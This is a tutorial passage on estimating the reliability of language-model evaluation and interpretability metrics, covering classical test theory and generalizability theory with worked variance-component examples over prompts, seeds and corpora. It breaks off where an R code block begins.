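# Estimating the Reliability of Interpretability and Evaluation Metrics Across Prompts, Seeds and Corpora

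## Metrics, error and what reliability means

In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers needed to know how much an exam mark depended on the pupil and how much on the day, the examiner or the choice of questions. The same problem now arises with language models, because a published score for a model, or for some part of its internal workings, depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. Anyone using the score needs to know how much other choices would have changed it.

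Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. Rewording the instruction above each question without changing its meaning lowers the score to 67%. Restoring the original wording but changing the random seed (the number that determines the random draws used to pick the model's words) gives 71%. Scores for a model's internal parts can also shift with the corpus, the body of text a researcher works from. For example, a description of an internal feature may fit well on encyclopedia articles but badly on computer code. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, begins with a similar example, in which a team ranks ten models on a reasoning benchmark, reruns it the next day and gets a different order, with the top two swapped, even though the models haven't changed.

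### How an evaluation produces a number

An evaluation starts with a set of items, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The evaluator puts each item in a prompt, the model generates an output, and a scoring rule turns the output into a number, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When no mechanical rule works, as with an essay, a person or another language model scores the output. The metric is usually the average score over all the items.

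Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, produces similar averages. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. Most interpretability tools take these numbers, called activations, as input.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. Its score is its accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain information about the property, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

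A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent a model's activations with a few active features out of many. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can recognize, such as legal citations or French text.

To find out whether a feature matches something recognizable, researchers often compute an autointerpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of the feature predicts when the feature is active. *C2R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, uses one model to write a description of a feature from 15 text samples and a second model to predict whether the feature will activate on 15 samples that the first model did not see. The paper scores 128 features per SAE, using activations from a text of two million tokens, so the result depends on that text and those samples as well as on the two models.

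A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behavior. A common test is to switch off the rest of the model, or overwrite its activations with those from a different input, and measure how much of the behavior remains.

A lens turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, so a researcher can see which tokens score highest partway through the model's computation. The simplest kind reuses the model's output layer. Others have their own parameters, which researchers estimate from a fitting corpus.

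### What an error bar over test items leaves out

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average score, across hypothetical repetitions of the study. Researchers use it to compute a confidence interval, a range constructed so that, over many repetitions, a stated share of such ranges (usually 95%) would contain the quantity being estimated. For an average over many items, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

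In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges researchers to report this kind of precision for language model evaluations. For the invented model, which is right 70% of the time, a single answer scored 0 or 1 has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of 1,000 independent answers has variance 0.21/1,000, which gives a standard error of 1.45 percentage points and an interval from 67.2% to 72.8%.

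That interval allows for luck in which questions came up. It makes no allowance for luck in the wording of the instruction, because all 1,000 answers came from the same wording and any advantage or handicap it carried is in every one of them. Suppose that, over an endless supply of questions, the model's accuracy would vary from one reasonable wording to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a study that picks one wording at random and asks n questions, the variance of the score, in squared percentage points, is then roughly

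2² + 2,100/n.

The second term shrinks as the test grows. The first stays where it is.

| Number of questions | Standard error from questions alone | 95% margin from questions alone | 95% margin with wording included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.45 points | ±2.8 | ±4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | ±0.9 | ±4.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | ±0.3 | ±3.9 |

An evaluator who uses a hundred times as many questions gets an error bar a tenth as wide, but barely reduces the uncertainty about how the model performs across reasonable wordings of the instructions. To reduce that uncertainty, the evaluator has to test more wordings.

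*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' writing and speech, points out that when a model gives the same ratings each time it runs with the same instruction, that agreement supports a conclusion only about that instruction and that model. Another instruction with the same rubric might have produced different ratings just as consistently.

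### Classical test theory

The oldest formal account of measurement error is classical test theory, which grew out of work on mental tests in the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score and an error:

X = T + E.

The true score T is the average that the same person, or model, would get over endless independent repetitions of the measurement. "True" here means only "what the procedure gives on average", and a bad procedure has true scores too. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no correlation with true scores. It follows that the variances add, σ²(X) = σ²(T) + σ²(E), and reliability is the share of the observed variance that true differences account for:

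reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X).

Reliability runs from 0, where all the differences between scores are noise, to 1, where none are. Researchers cannot observe T, but they can estimate reliability by measuring the same objects twice. If the errors in the two measurements have equal variance and are independent of each other, the two sets of scores have only T in common. Their covariance is then σ²(T), and their correlation is the reliability.

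Rearranging the reliability ratio gives the standard error of measurement, σ(X) × √(1 − reliability), which is the typical size of the error in a single object's score. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90, on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of measurement is then 1.58 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points on each side of a model's score. On a crowded leaderboard, that interval includes many other models' scores.

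A metric can have a small standard error and still be unreliable, because reliability also depends on how much the objects being measured differ. Suppose the true accuracies of a group of leading models all lie close to 70%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Each model answers its own random draw of 10,000 questions, and for simplicity this sampling is the only source of error. The standard error is 0.46 points, which most people would call excellent. But the variance of the true scores is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance of the errors is 0.21, so the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.21) = 0.30, and the other 70% of the variance in observed scores is noise. If two of the models truly differ by 0.3 points, the better one will score higher in only about two replications out of three.

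Suppose a mixed group of old and new, small and large models has true accuracies with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test of just 100 questions would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly ten times that of the longer test, yet its reliability would be around 0.83. It distinguishes between its models far better than the longer test does because their true accuracies vary more.

Reliability is a property of scores in a particular population, so a figure from one set of models does not carry over to another. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that when every strong model gets almost every benchmark item right, the items no longer separate those models, and reliability among them falls sharply even if the coefficient for the full range of models remains high. The ordinary standard error does not reveal this problem, since it is only 0.3 percentage points for a model that answers 99%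 of 1,000 questions correctly.

The statistic a study needs depends on its claim. A claim that a model solves 70% of a class of problems, plus or minus one percentage point, requires a standard error that includes all relevant sources of error. A claim that one model outranks another, or that some features are more interpretable than others, also requires evidence that the scores can distinguish between those models or features.

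### Reliability and validity

A reliable score does not necessarily measure what its name suggests. Whether it does is a question of validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but always reads two degrees too high. The chapter also describes a benchmark that has a reliability coefficient of 0.95 but might be measuring how much of the test had leaked into each model's training data. Some judges consistently favor whichever of two answers is presented first. Averaging over more comparisons will not remove this preference, and a second judge with the same preference will agree with the first. Interpretability metrics can have the same problem. A probe for truthfulness might reach 95% accuracy under every seed because the false sentences in its data happen to share a word that the true ones lack.

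Validity depends on reliability, but not the reverse. Under the classical assumptions, and if the errors are unrelated to the outside criterion, a score's correlation with that criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For the leading models above, the reliability is 0.30, so the correlation can be at most about 0.55, however well the questions are chosen.

Lee Cronbach, the psychologist who developed much of the modern theory, held that researchers validate a proposed interpretation of a test score rather than the test itself, because one test can serve many purposes. In the memoir *Lee J. Cronbach*, his former student Shavelson (2009) adds that Cronbach did not think reliability justified every sacrifice. A test maker can raise reliability by making the questions nearly alike, but the test then covers less of what it was meant to cover.

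### From one error term to several

Cronbach helped make classical reliability easy to compute with a 1951 paper that presented the coefficient now known as Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from a single sitting of a test by looking at how its items vary together. But he grew dissatisfied with classical theory. Shavelson explains that different methods of estimating reliability count different things as error. For example, remembering an earlier answer counts toward the true score when people take the same test twice, because it makes their answers more consistent, but not when they take two different forms of the test. Classical theory puts everything other than the true score, T, into a single error term, E, so the formula looks the same even though what E includes depends on the estimation method.

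The same problem has reappeared with AI judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a single judge that uses one wording of its instructions to mark a set of responses against yes-or-no criteria. A researcher can calculate a classical coefficient from the resulting grid of verdicts, and it may look like reassuring evidence about the judge, but it describes the set of responses. The grid contains only one judge and one wording, so it has no variation between scorers. The judge's errors are mixed into the differences between responses and between criteria, and no statistic computed from those differences can separate them.

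Cronbach and the psychologist Goldine Gleser set out to write a handbook of measurement, but found that reliability, supposedly the familiar part, was not understood well enough to build on. Their work on this problem became generalizability theory. Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Gleser published the first article on it in 1963, describing it in the title as a liberalization of reliability theory. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended it to measurements in which two aspects of the procedure vary at once. In 1972, the same three and Harinder Nanda published the full theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, write that most researchers date the theory from that book, but that its origins could be traced back to the 1920s.

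Generalizability theory replaces E, the single error term of classical test theory, with several named sources of error. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* traces the theory to classical test theory and the analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing variation among its causes. A facet is a source of variation in how the measurement is made, such as the form or occasion of a school test, or the prompt, seed or corpus used with a language model. The theory assigns a share of the variance to each facet and to each interaction, such as when a change of wording helps some models and hurts others.

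Shavelson shows why this is useful with a case from the 1980s, when the US Congress ordered a study of how to measure job performance in the armed forces. Judges watched service members carry out samples of their work, such as repairing a jet engine, and nobody knew whether the judges would agree. The analysis found negligible disagreement between judges, but results varied substantially with the choice of tasks. The advice was to use one well-trained judge and spend the savings on more tasks. A single reliability coefficient could have shown that the scores were unreliable, but not whether the judges or the tasks were responsible.

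The theory also treats a score as an estimate of the universe score instead of the true score. The universe score is the average an object would get over all the measurement conditions the investigator would accept as equally good. In *Generalizability Theory*, a review of work on the theory from 1973 to 1980, Shavelson and Webb (1981) stress that different investigators may accept different conditions. The same data can therefore yield more than one generalizability coefficient, the theory's counterpart of classical reliability, depending on the range of conditions the investigator wants to generalize over.

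## Deciding what a score should hold across

Researchers have to decide what a metric is for before they can divide its variance among its sources. Brennan explains the choices involved through an invented investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. Smith starts by describing the essay prompts she would consider and the raters she would trust to mark the essays. Every pairing of prompt and rater she would accept belongs to her universe of admissible observations.

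The universe of generalization is the set of measurement conditions across which an investigator wants a score to hold. It may be narrower than the universe of admissible observations, as when Smith studies many prompts but a colleague cares about only three of them. Evaluators of language models can also choose this set, and they have to state their choice, because a reader who sees five instruction wordings cannot tell which others the evaluator would have accepted.

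### The object of measurement

The object of measurement is what the scores should distinguish. The easiest way to identify it is to ask what a reader will compare or choose between. A company picking a supplier chooses between models, a researcher who says some features are more interpretable than others compares features, and someone who uses an AI judge to filter training data chooses between responses.

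The same data can serve more than one purpose. If 20 models answer 500 questions, someone compiling a leaderboard treats the models as the objects. Someone deciding which questions to keep in the test treats the questions as the objects and the models as a facet.

A wrong choice is hard to notice because the calculation still produces a result. Suppose a lab compares two training methods by training one model with each and asking both models 10,000 questions. The objects are the methods, and each model is a single draw from all the models its method could have produced. The lab has measured two models precisely, but it doesn't know how much either method's results vary from one training run to the next.

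### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random if the levels used stand for a larger set, and fixed if the claim covers only the levels used. If repeating the study with new levels and getting a different result would count against the claim, the facet is random. Brennan's second investigator, Sam Jones, would repeat Smith's study with new raters but the same essay prompts, so for Jones the raters are random and the prompts are fixed.

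Brennan's example shows how much this choice can matter. Each person writes on three prompts, and two raters mark every essay. The variance of people's universe scores is 0.25. Another 0.05 comes from some people doing better than others on these particular prompts, and 0.04 comes from the other errors that affect people's rank order. Smith wants to generalize to other prompts, so he counts the 0.05 as error and gets a generalizability coefficient of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05 + 0.04) = 0.74. Jones counts it as a real difference between people and gets 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88, but can't infer how people would do on other prompts.

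An evaluator who runs every model with one template (the standard text placed around each question) has made the same choice as Jones, often without saying so. The results then show how the models perform with that template. This is reasonable if a product will always use that exact text, but it isn't enough to show that one model reasons better than another. Evaluators can likewise fix the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, if the product will always use that setting.

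Researchers cannot hold every condition fixed. If every repetition used exactly the same conditions, all error would be zero by definition, and Brennan points out that no measurement procedure is that precise.

Classical methods of estimating reliability differ in what they count as error because they hold different facets fixed. In NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides, test-retest reliability fixes the items and lets the occasion vary, while Cronbach's alpha fixes the occasion and lets the items vary. Parallel-forms reliability lets both vary and is almost always the lowest of the three. Rerunning a benchmark five times is a test-retest study, so even if the five runs agree closely, another set of questions might rank the models differently.

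Calling a facet random also requires levels that could plausibly represent the larger set. Ten templates written by one researcher represent, at best, the templates that researcher would write. Having only one level, like the single AI judge in the previous section, is worse. NCME, following Brennan, calls this "the problem of one" and warns that the resulting reliability figures are biased.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

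Herbert Clark described this problem in the psychology of language in 1973. *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* criticized experiments that treated their participants as a sample from a larger population but their words as the whole population. On Stanford University's *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration* page, Clark describes the resulting statistical claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

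Suppose a psychologist measures how quickly people recognize 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Across the whole language, people recognize the two classes equally fast on average, but individual words differ with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The gap between the average noun and the average verb in the experiment then has a standard deviation of 40 × √(2/20), or about 12.6 milliseconds, from the choice of words alone. With enough participants, the standard error across people might be only 4 milliseconds. A test based only on that error would give a significant difference between nouns and verbs about 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Adding participants would raise this false positive rate further, because it shrinks the standard error across people without reducing the variation from the choice of words.

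These numbers are plausible. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

Clark's remedy combined F1, a test that treats participants as random, with F2, a test that treats items as random. The combined statistic, minF′ = F1 × F2/(F1 + F2), is large only when both F1 and F2 are large. Schuurman (2011), in seminar slides on the dispute, gives a case in which an effect was significant by F1 and marginal by F2 but not significant by minF′ (p = 0.195).

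*How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen, 1999) is the best-known reply. As Schuurman summarizes it, Clark's argument assumes that researchers pick the items for each condition randomly and independently, but they often match the words in the two conditions instead, or counterbalance them so that each word appears in every condition for different participants. Careful matching or counterbalancing removes most of the bias in F1, while minF′ is needlessly strict. Forster and Dickinson had also found minF′ very conservative when items varied little.

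Both sides of this dispute apply to language models. Giving every model the same questions works like counterbalancing, because a hard question lowers every model's score, but it does not remove the advantage a particular model has on particular questions. Some interpretability studies closely resemble the experiments Clark criticized. A researcher might report that a feature is more active on 30 harmful requests than on 30 harmless ones and base the error bar on the thousands of tokens in them. But the study has only 60 requests, and the two sets may differ in length or topic as well as harmfulness.

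### Yarkoni's wider charge

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended the argument from words to other features of a study. Yarkoni writes that psychologists routinely model variation between people, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalize over them. Their verbal conclusions are therefore much broader than their statistics allow.

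*There is no generalizability crisis* (Lakens, Tunç and Tunç, 2022) objects that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a hypothetical concept, and that such a concept is more than the sum of its measurements. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (Donkin and colleagues, 2021) argues that generalization comes from a theory of what different cases have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings cannot supply that theory. It adds that people's behavior changes when their knowledge changes, so past observations are a poor guide.

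The first objection is strong against a claim that a model is honest, since no list of tests covers everything honesty involves. It is weaker against a claim about accuracy on arithmetic problems across instruction wordings, because an evaluator can state rules for which wordings to admit. The second objection is fair when prompts are of a new kind. Someone who knows that a model tends to choose the first option when unsure can predict which formats will change its score, which they couldn't do from a standard deviation over ten old prompts. But neither objection justifies a study that used only one wording, because it has no evidence about other wordings and hasn't tested a theory about them.

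### Which prompts count as equivalent

A workable rule is to admit a prompt if it sets the same task, gives the model the same information, leaves the answer key unchanged, and could plausibly have been written by a person. Evaluators can err by admitting prompts that break this rule or by excluding prompts that meet it.

Testing only near-identical paraphrases understates how much a score varies with wording. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across all reasonable wordings but only 0.3 points across small edits of any one of them, an evaluator who tests ten versions that differ by a comma or a "please" will measure only the 0.3 points and conclude that wording hardly matters, although all ten share whatever advantage the original wording had. Asking a language model to paraphrase one starting prompt carries the same risk, so it is safer to collect prompts from several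 people writing independently.

Other paraphrases change the task and add variance unrelated to wording. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It scores about 60% if it has to write its own answers, and about 70% if it chooses from four options, because a quarter of its guesses are then right. Mixing the two formats in one study would make this ten-point gap look like sensitivity to wording.

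Stanford AIMS Lab treats switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, adding "Let's think step by step" and reordering a prompt's worked examples as forms of prompt sensitivity. Such changes can alter rankings even at temperature 0. Whether they belong in one facet depends on the claim. A request for step-by-step reasoning is one more prompt if the claim is about how a model serves people who phrase requests differently, but it changes the task if the claim is about what the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. An evaluator interested in both claims can make format a fixed facet and test several wordings within each format.

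### When a corpus difference is error

Suppose the description "legal citations" predicts a feature's activity well on encyclopedia articles but badly on computer code. If the researcher claims that the description fits the feature in text generally, the drop is error, because the score depends on which corpus the researcher picked. The drop is a finding if the researcher is studying whether the feature behaves differently in code.

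It also helps to imagine a replication and ask whether a low score on a new corpus would count against the claim. The researcher should answer before seeing the scores. A researcher who sets out to describe a feature in all text, but calls it encyclopedia-specific after seeing the score drop on other corpora, is reinterpreting error as a finding. The narrower claim may be a good hypothesis, but it needs to be tested on new data.

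Even a planned comparison has to show that scores differ more between corpora than between two batches from the same corpus. Suppose the description scores 0.80 on a batch of encyclopedia text and 0.65 on a batch of code. If a second encyclopedia batch scores 0.68, the two encyclopedia batches differ by 0.12, so the 0.15 gap between encyclopedia text and code is weak evidence that the description does worse on code. The same check applies to the text used to fit a lens.

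When a study has only three corpora, such as an encyclopedia, code and forum posts, treating corpus as a fixed facet is usually easier to justify. The three are not a random sample of all text, and three levels give only a very rough estimate of the variance between corpora.

### Crossed and nested facets

Two facets are crossed, written with ×, if every level of one is paired with every level of the other. One facet is nested in another, written with a colon, if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. If an evaluator tries the same five templates on every question, templates and questions are crossed. If the evaluator instead rewrites each question five times, the rewordings are nested in the questions, because each rewording belongs to only one question.

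Which applies depends on whether "level 3" means the same thing everywhere. Getting this wrong leads to comparisons of things that share only a label. For example, feature 512 in one SAE is generally unrelated to feature 512 in an SAE trained from another seed.

Nesting merges sources of variance. If each model answers its own random draw of questions, as the leading models did in the previous section's example, a model can do well because its questions were easy. Question difficulty cancels out of the comparison when all the models answer the same set. Brennan therefore recommends a fully crossed design for a G study, the study that estimates the variance components. A researcher can use its results to predict how a nested design would perform, but usually cannot do the reverse.

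Nested designs can still suit routine use. When Brennan gives each of the three essay prompts its own pair of raters, the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.76, because each person's average draws on six raters instead of two for the same number of ratings.

### Four kinds of seed

A paper that reports a result "over five seeds" may have repeated any of four things.

| Seed | What a new value changes | When it matters |
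|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model's initial weights and the order of its training data | Claims about a training method or architecture; trained models are nested in methods |
| Tool training | The initial state and data order of a probe or SAE | Claims about what the tool finds in a model; features are nested in SAEs |
| Output sampling | The words a model picks when it answers, explains or judges | Any claim based on sampled text; runs are nested in each combination of model, item and prompt |
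| Draw of examples | The test items, worked examples, training split or scoring texts | Claims that reach beyond those examples; crossed with models if all models share the draw |

Repeating a measurement across one source of variation gives no information about the others. If a researcher resamples the explanations of an SAE's features five times and the average score barely moves, a retrained SAE could still contain quite different features. A researcher can safely fix the model training seed only when the claim is about one particular released model.

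Many programs use one seed for all their random choices. Changing that seed shows the total effect of those choices but not which of them matters. To find out, researchers can give each choice its own seed and vary the seeds separately.

### Models × items × prompts, with repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank models (m). Every model answers every item (i) under every prompt template (p), and does so in several runs (r). Runs are nested in the combinations of the other three, because the third run of one model has no connection with the third run of another. The design is r:(m × i × p), and a single score is

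X_mipr = μ + ν_m + ν_i + ν_p + ν_mi + ν_mp + ν_ip + ν_mip + ν_r:mip.

Here μ is the overall average and each ν is a deviation from it that averages to zero. The model treats these effects as uncorrelated, so the variance of a single score is the sum of eight variance components:

σ²(X_mipr) = σ²(m) + σ²(i) + σ²(p) + σ²(mi) + σ²(mp) + σ²(ip) + σ²(mip) + σ²(r:mip).

The table shows how the evaluator should treat each component if items and runs are random. "Level only" means the component adds error to a model's own score but cancels out in comparisons between models.

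| Component | Source | Prompts random | Prompts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(m) | Some models are better overall | Signal | Signal |
| σ²(i) | Some items are harder for all models | Level only | Level only |
| σ²(p) | Some prompts raise all scores | Level only | Not error |
| σ²(mi) | Some models do better on certain items | Error | Error |
| σ²(mp) | Some models do better with certain prompts | Error | Signal |
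| σ²(ip) | Some prompts make certain items easier | Level only | Level only |
| σ²(mip) | Some models do better on certain items with certain prompts | Error | Error |
| σ²(r:mip) | Luck in a single run | Error | Error |

A model's universe score is μ + ν_m when prompts are treated as random. Treating them as fixed adds the averages of ν_p and ν_mp over the chosen prompts, so a model that happens to do especially well on those prompts keeps that advantage in its universe score.

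Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with one prompt and one run, an evaluator cannot tell a model's particular strength on a question from a lucky guess. Several prompts let the evaluator estimate σ²(mi), but separating σ²(mip) from run-to-run variation requires repeated runs of the same model, item and prompt.

### Features × corpora, with repeated draws

Now suppose a researcher wants to know which features (f) of one SAE have accurate descriptions, and scores each feature on several corpora (c). Testing a description requires text in which the feature is active, so each feature usually needs its own examples. The researcher takes several independent draws (d) of examples for every feature in every corpus. The draws are nested in the combinations of feature and corpus, giving the design d:(f × c):

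X_fcd = μ + ν_f + ν_c + ν_fc + ν_d:fc

σ²(X_fcd) = σ²(f) + σ²(c) + σ²(fc) + σ²(d:fc).

NCME describes an English test with the same structure. Every examinee writes on the same tasks, but different raters mark each examinee's work on each task.

The component σ²(f) reflects differences between features that persist across corpora, and σ²(c) reflects corpora on which all descriptions do better or worse. The interaction, σ²(fc), arises when a corpus suits some descriptions more than others. If corpora are random and the researcher wants one ranking of features for text in general, σ²(fc) counts as error. If corpora are fixed and the researcher wants to know where each description works, σ²(fc) is the variation of interest, and the researcher should report a score for each corpus. With only one draw per combination of feature and corpus, σ²(fc) can't be separated from the variance between draws,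 σ²(d:fc), so a description that fails on code looks the same as one that scored badly because of an unlucky draw.

If all features can share the same batches of text, the design becomes f × (d:c), and the last component splits into σ²(d:c) and σ²(fd:c). σ²(d:c) is the variance from some batches being easier than others for every feature, and it cancels when the researcher compares features. To extend the claim to retrained SAEs, the researcher adds a tool training seed (s), with features nested in it, and scores every feature on every corpus, which gives the design (f:s) × c. The variance between seeds then measures how much the average quality of the descriptions changes between SAEs.

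## Estimating how much each source contributes to the variance

Researchers can't observe variance components directly, because every score combines all the effects. A G study estimates them by comparing averages. For example, features' average scores differ partly because some descriptions are better than others and partly because of chance variation that averaging hasn't removed. Researchers use repeated scores for the same feature to estimate how much the averages would vary by chance alone, then subtract that amount from the observed variation.

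### The model and its mean squares

Suppose a researcher scores the descriptions of n_f features on n_c corpora and takes n_d independent draws of examples for every combination of feature and corpus, called a cell. The model from the previous section is

X_fcd = μ + ν_f + ν_c + ν_fc + ν_d:fc.

Here μ is the overall average, and ν_f, ν_c and ν_fc are the effects of the feature, the corpus and their interaction. The last term, ν_d:fc, is the residual, which combines the random variation of a single draw with anything else the researcher didn't record. This is a random-effects model, so it assumes each effect is sampled at random from a population with a mean of zero and its own variance.

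The researcher first computes four mean squares. Bars mark averages, so X̄_f is the average of feature f's scores and X̄ is the average of all scores.

MS(f) = n_c n_d Σ(X̄_f − X̄)² / (n_f − 1)

MS(c) = n_f n_d Σ(X̄_c − X̄)² / (n_c − 1)

MS(fc) = n_d Σ(X̄_fc − X̄_f − X̄_c + X̄)² / [(n_f − 1)(n_c − 1)]

MS(d:fc) = Σ(X_fcd − X̄_fc)² / [n_f n_c (n_d − 1)]

Each divisor is the number of degrees of freedom, meaning the number of deviations that can vary independently.

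The draws in one cell share every term of the model except the last, so they differ only through ν_d:fc, and the expected value of MS(d:fc) is σ²(d:fc). A feature's average contains ν_f, the average of its n_c interaction effects and the average of its n_c n_d draw effects. It also contains the average corpus effect, but that is the same for every feature and cancels. The variance of the feature averages is therefore σ²(f) + σ²(fc)/n_c + σ²(d:fc)/(n_c n_d). MS(f) is n_c n_d times their sample variance, so multiplying through gives its expected value. The same argument works for corpora and for cells:

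E[MS(f)] = σ²(d:fc) + n_d σ²(fc) + n_c n_d σ²(f)

E[MS(c)] = σ²(d:fc) + n_d σ²(fc) + n_f n_d σ²(c)

E[MS(fc)] = σ²(d:fc) + n_d σ²(fc)

E[MS(d:fc)] = σ²(d:fc)

West Virginia University's *Supplemental Text Material* derives the same result for features by expanding the squared totals term by term. To estimate the variance components, the researcher replaces the expected mean squares with the observed ones and solves the four equations by subtraction.

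### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, a researcher scores 50 features on 4 corpora with 5 draws per cell. The mean squares are 0.30 for features, 0.62 for corpora, 0.10 for the interaction and 0.02 for the residual.

| Component | Calculation | Estimate | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, σ²(f) | (0.30 − 0.10)/(4 × 5) | 0.010 | 20.8% | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| Corpora, σ²(c) | (0.62 − 0.10)/(50 × 5) | 0.00208 | 4.3% | 0.0006 to 0.07 |
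| Feature × corpus, σ²(fc) | (0.10 − 0.02)/5 | 0.016 | 33.3% | 0.012 to 0.022 |
| Residual, σ²(d:fc) | 0.02 | 0.020 | 41.6% | 0.018 to 0.022 |

The components add up to 0.04808, the variance of a single score. About a fifth of that variance comes from lasting differences between descriptions. The interaction is larger, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.10 for features, so a description's advantage on one corpus poorly predicts its advantage on another. Random variation between draws accounts for the largest share. These shares apply to one draw from one corpus, and averaging over more corpora or draws changes them (see the next section).

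Corpora have the largest mean square but the smallest variance component. Each corpus average is taken over 250 scores, so even small differences between corpora produce a large mean square. Mean squares can't be compared directly, so the researcher has to solve for the variance components and compare those.

Mean squares are also easy to misuse in significance tests. If corpora are random, the test for differences between features divides the feature mean square, 0.30, by the interaction mean square, 0.10, which gives 3. Dividing by the residual mean square instead gives 15 and greatly overstates the evidence, because it ignores the chance variation from which corpora the researcher picked.

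The intervals in the table come from Satterthwaite's approximation, which treats each estimate as a scaled chi-squared variable with matching degrees of freedom. Purdue University's lecture slides *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects* give the formulas.

### Adding a second facet

A design with two facets has eight variance components. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates them on simulated ratings of 120 responses in which English learners ask a professor for more time. Three language models act as judges and rate every response from 0 to 5, under four wordings of the instructions and in five runs. In the formulas below, a stands for the response (the learner's answer), p for the prompt, j for the judge and r for the run.

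| Component | What a large value would mean | Share |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(a) | Some responses are better under all prompts and judges | 67.5% |
| σ²(p) | Some wordings produce higher ratings for all responses | 3.3% |
| σ²(j) | Some judges are more generous | 4.8% |
| σ²(ap) | A change of wording alters which responses rate highest | 3.2% |
| σ²(aj) | Judges disagree about which responses are better | 9.5% |
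| σ²(pj) | A wording makes one judge more generous but not another | 0.5% |
| σ²(apj) | A wording changes how one judge rates particular responses | 4.5% |
| σ²(r:apj) | Ratings change when the same judge repeats the same task | 6.7% |

The largest source of error is disagreement between judges about particular responses, σ²(aj). Repeating the runs of a single judge can't reveal it.

The expected mean squares follow a simple rule when all facets are random. The expected mean square for an effect includes every component whose label contains all of that effect's letters. The multiplier of each component is the product of the sample sizes for the letters it lacks. For responses this gives

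E[MS(a)] = σ²(r:apj) + n_r σ²(apj) + n_r n_j σ²(ap) + n_r n_p σ²(aj) + n_r n_p n_j σ²(a).

No single mean square matches the first four terms, so the researcher has to combine three:

σ̂²(a) = [MS(a) − MS(ap) − MS(aj) + MS(apj)] / (n_p n_j n_r).

MS(apj) goes back in because subtracting both MS(ap) and MS(aj) removes the terms they share twice.

### Why a study needs repeats, and what to repeat

With only one draw per cell, MS(d:fc) has zero degrees of freedom and can't be computed. The expected value of MS(fc) becomes σ²(fc) + σ²(d:fc), and no other equation separates the two. In the 50-feature study, the researcher would get a combined component of about 0.036 and couldn't tell whether descriptions fail on particular corpora or the draws are too small. The first problem calls for more corpora, and the second for larger or more numerous draws. The researcher could still estimate the feature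 component, because subtracting MS(fc) from MS(f) cancels the combined term.

Some tools, such as SAEs, give the same output whenever they receive the same text, so rerunning them on that text gives a residual variance of zero. This doesn't show how much the score would vary in a new study. To estimate that, the researcher needs to repeat the measurement while varying something that a replication would change, such as the sample of text, the data split used to train a probe, or the tool's training seed.

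Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, faced this problem with multiple-choice benchmarks, which they scored deterministically. They used 16 prompt configurations as the repeats, combining four instruction wordings with four orders of the answer options. A single configuration measured question difficulty poorly, with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model.

They did not count the number of solved examples in the prompt as a repeat, because papers report it by name, as in "two-shot accuracy". On ARC-Easy's science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings would put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hide the change in order.

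Training seeds can serve as repeated measurements only if the objects being measured are the same under every seed. Li and Ni measured how consistently each dimension of an image classifier's internal representation scored the same images after retraining. The average reliability was 0.003, because dimension 7 of one network generally doesn't correspond to dimension 7 of another. They then used half of the test images to find the rotation that best aligned the networks, and reliability on the other half rose to 0.813. A researcher who retrains an SAE has to match features in a similar way before treating them as the same objects, or else treat them as nested in seeds.

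### Fitting the model in R

The usual software is lme4, a package for the statistical language R, which Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014) describe in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*. The data need one row per score, with columns for the feature, the corpus and the score. The model for the 50-feature study is

```r
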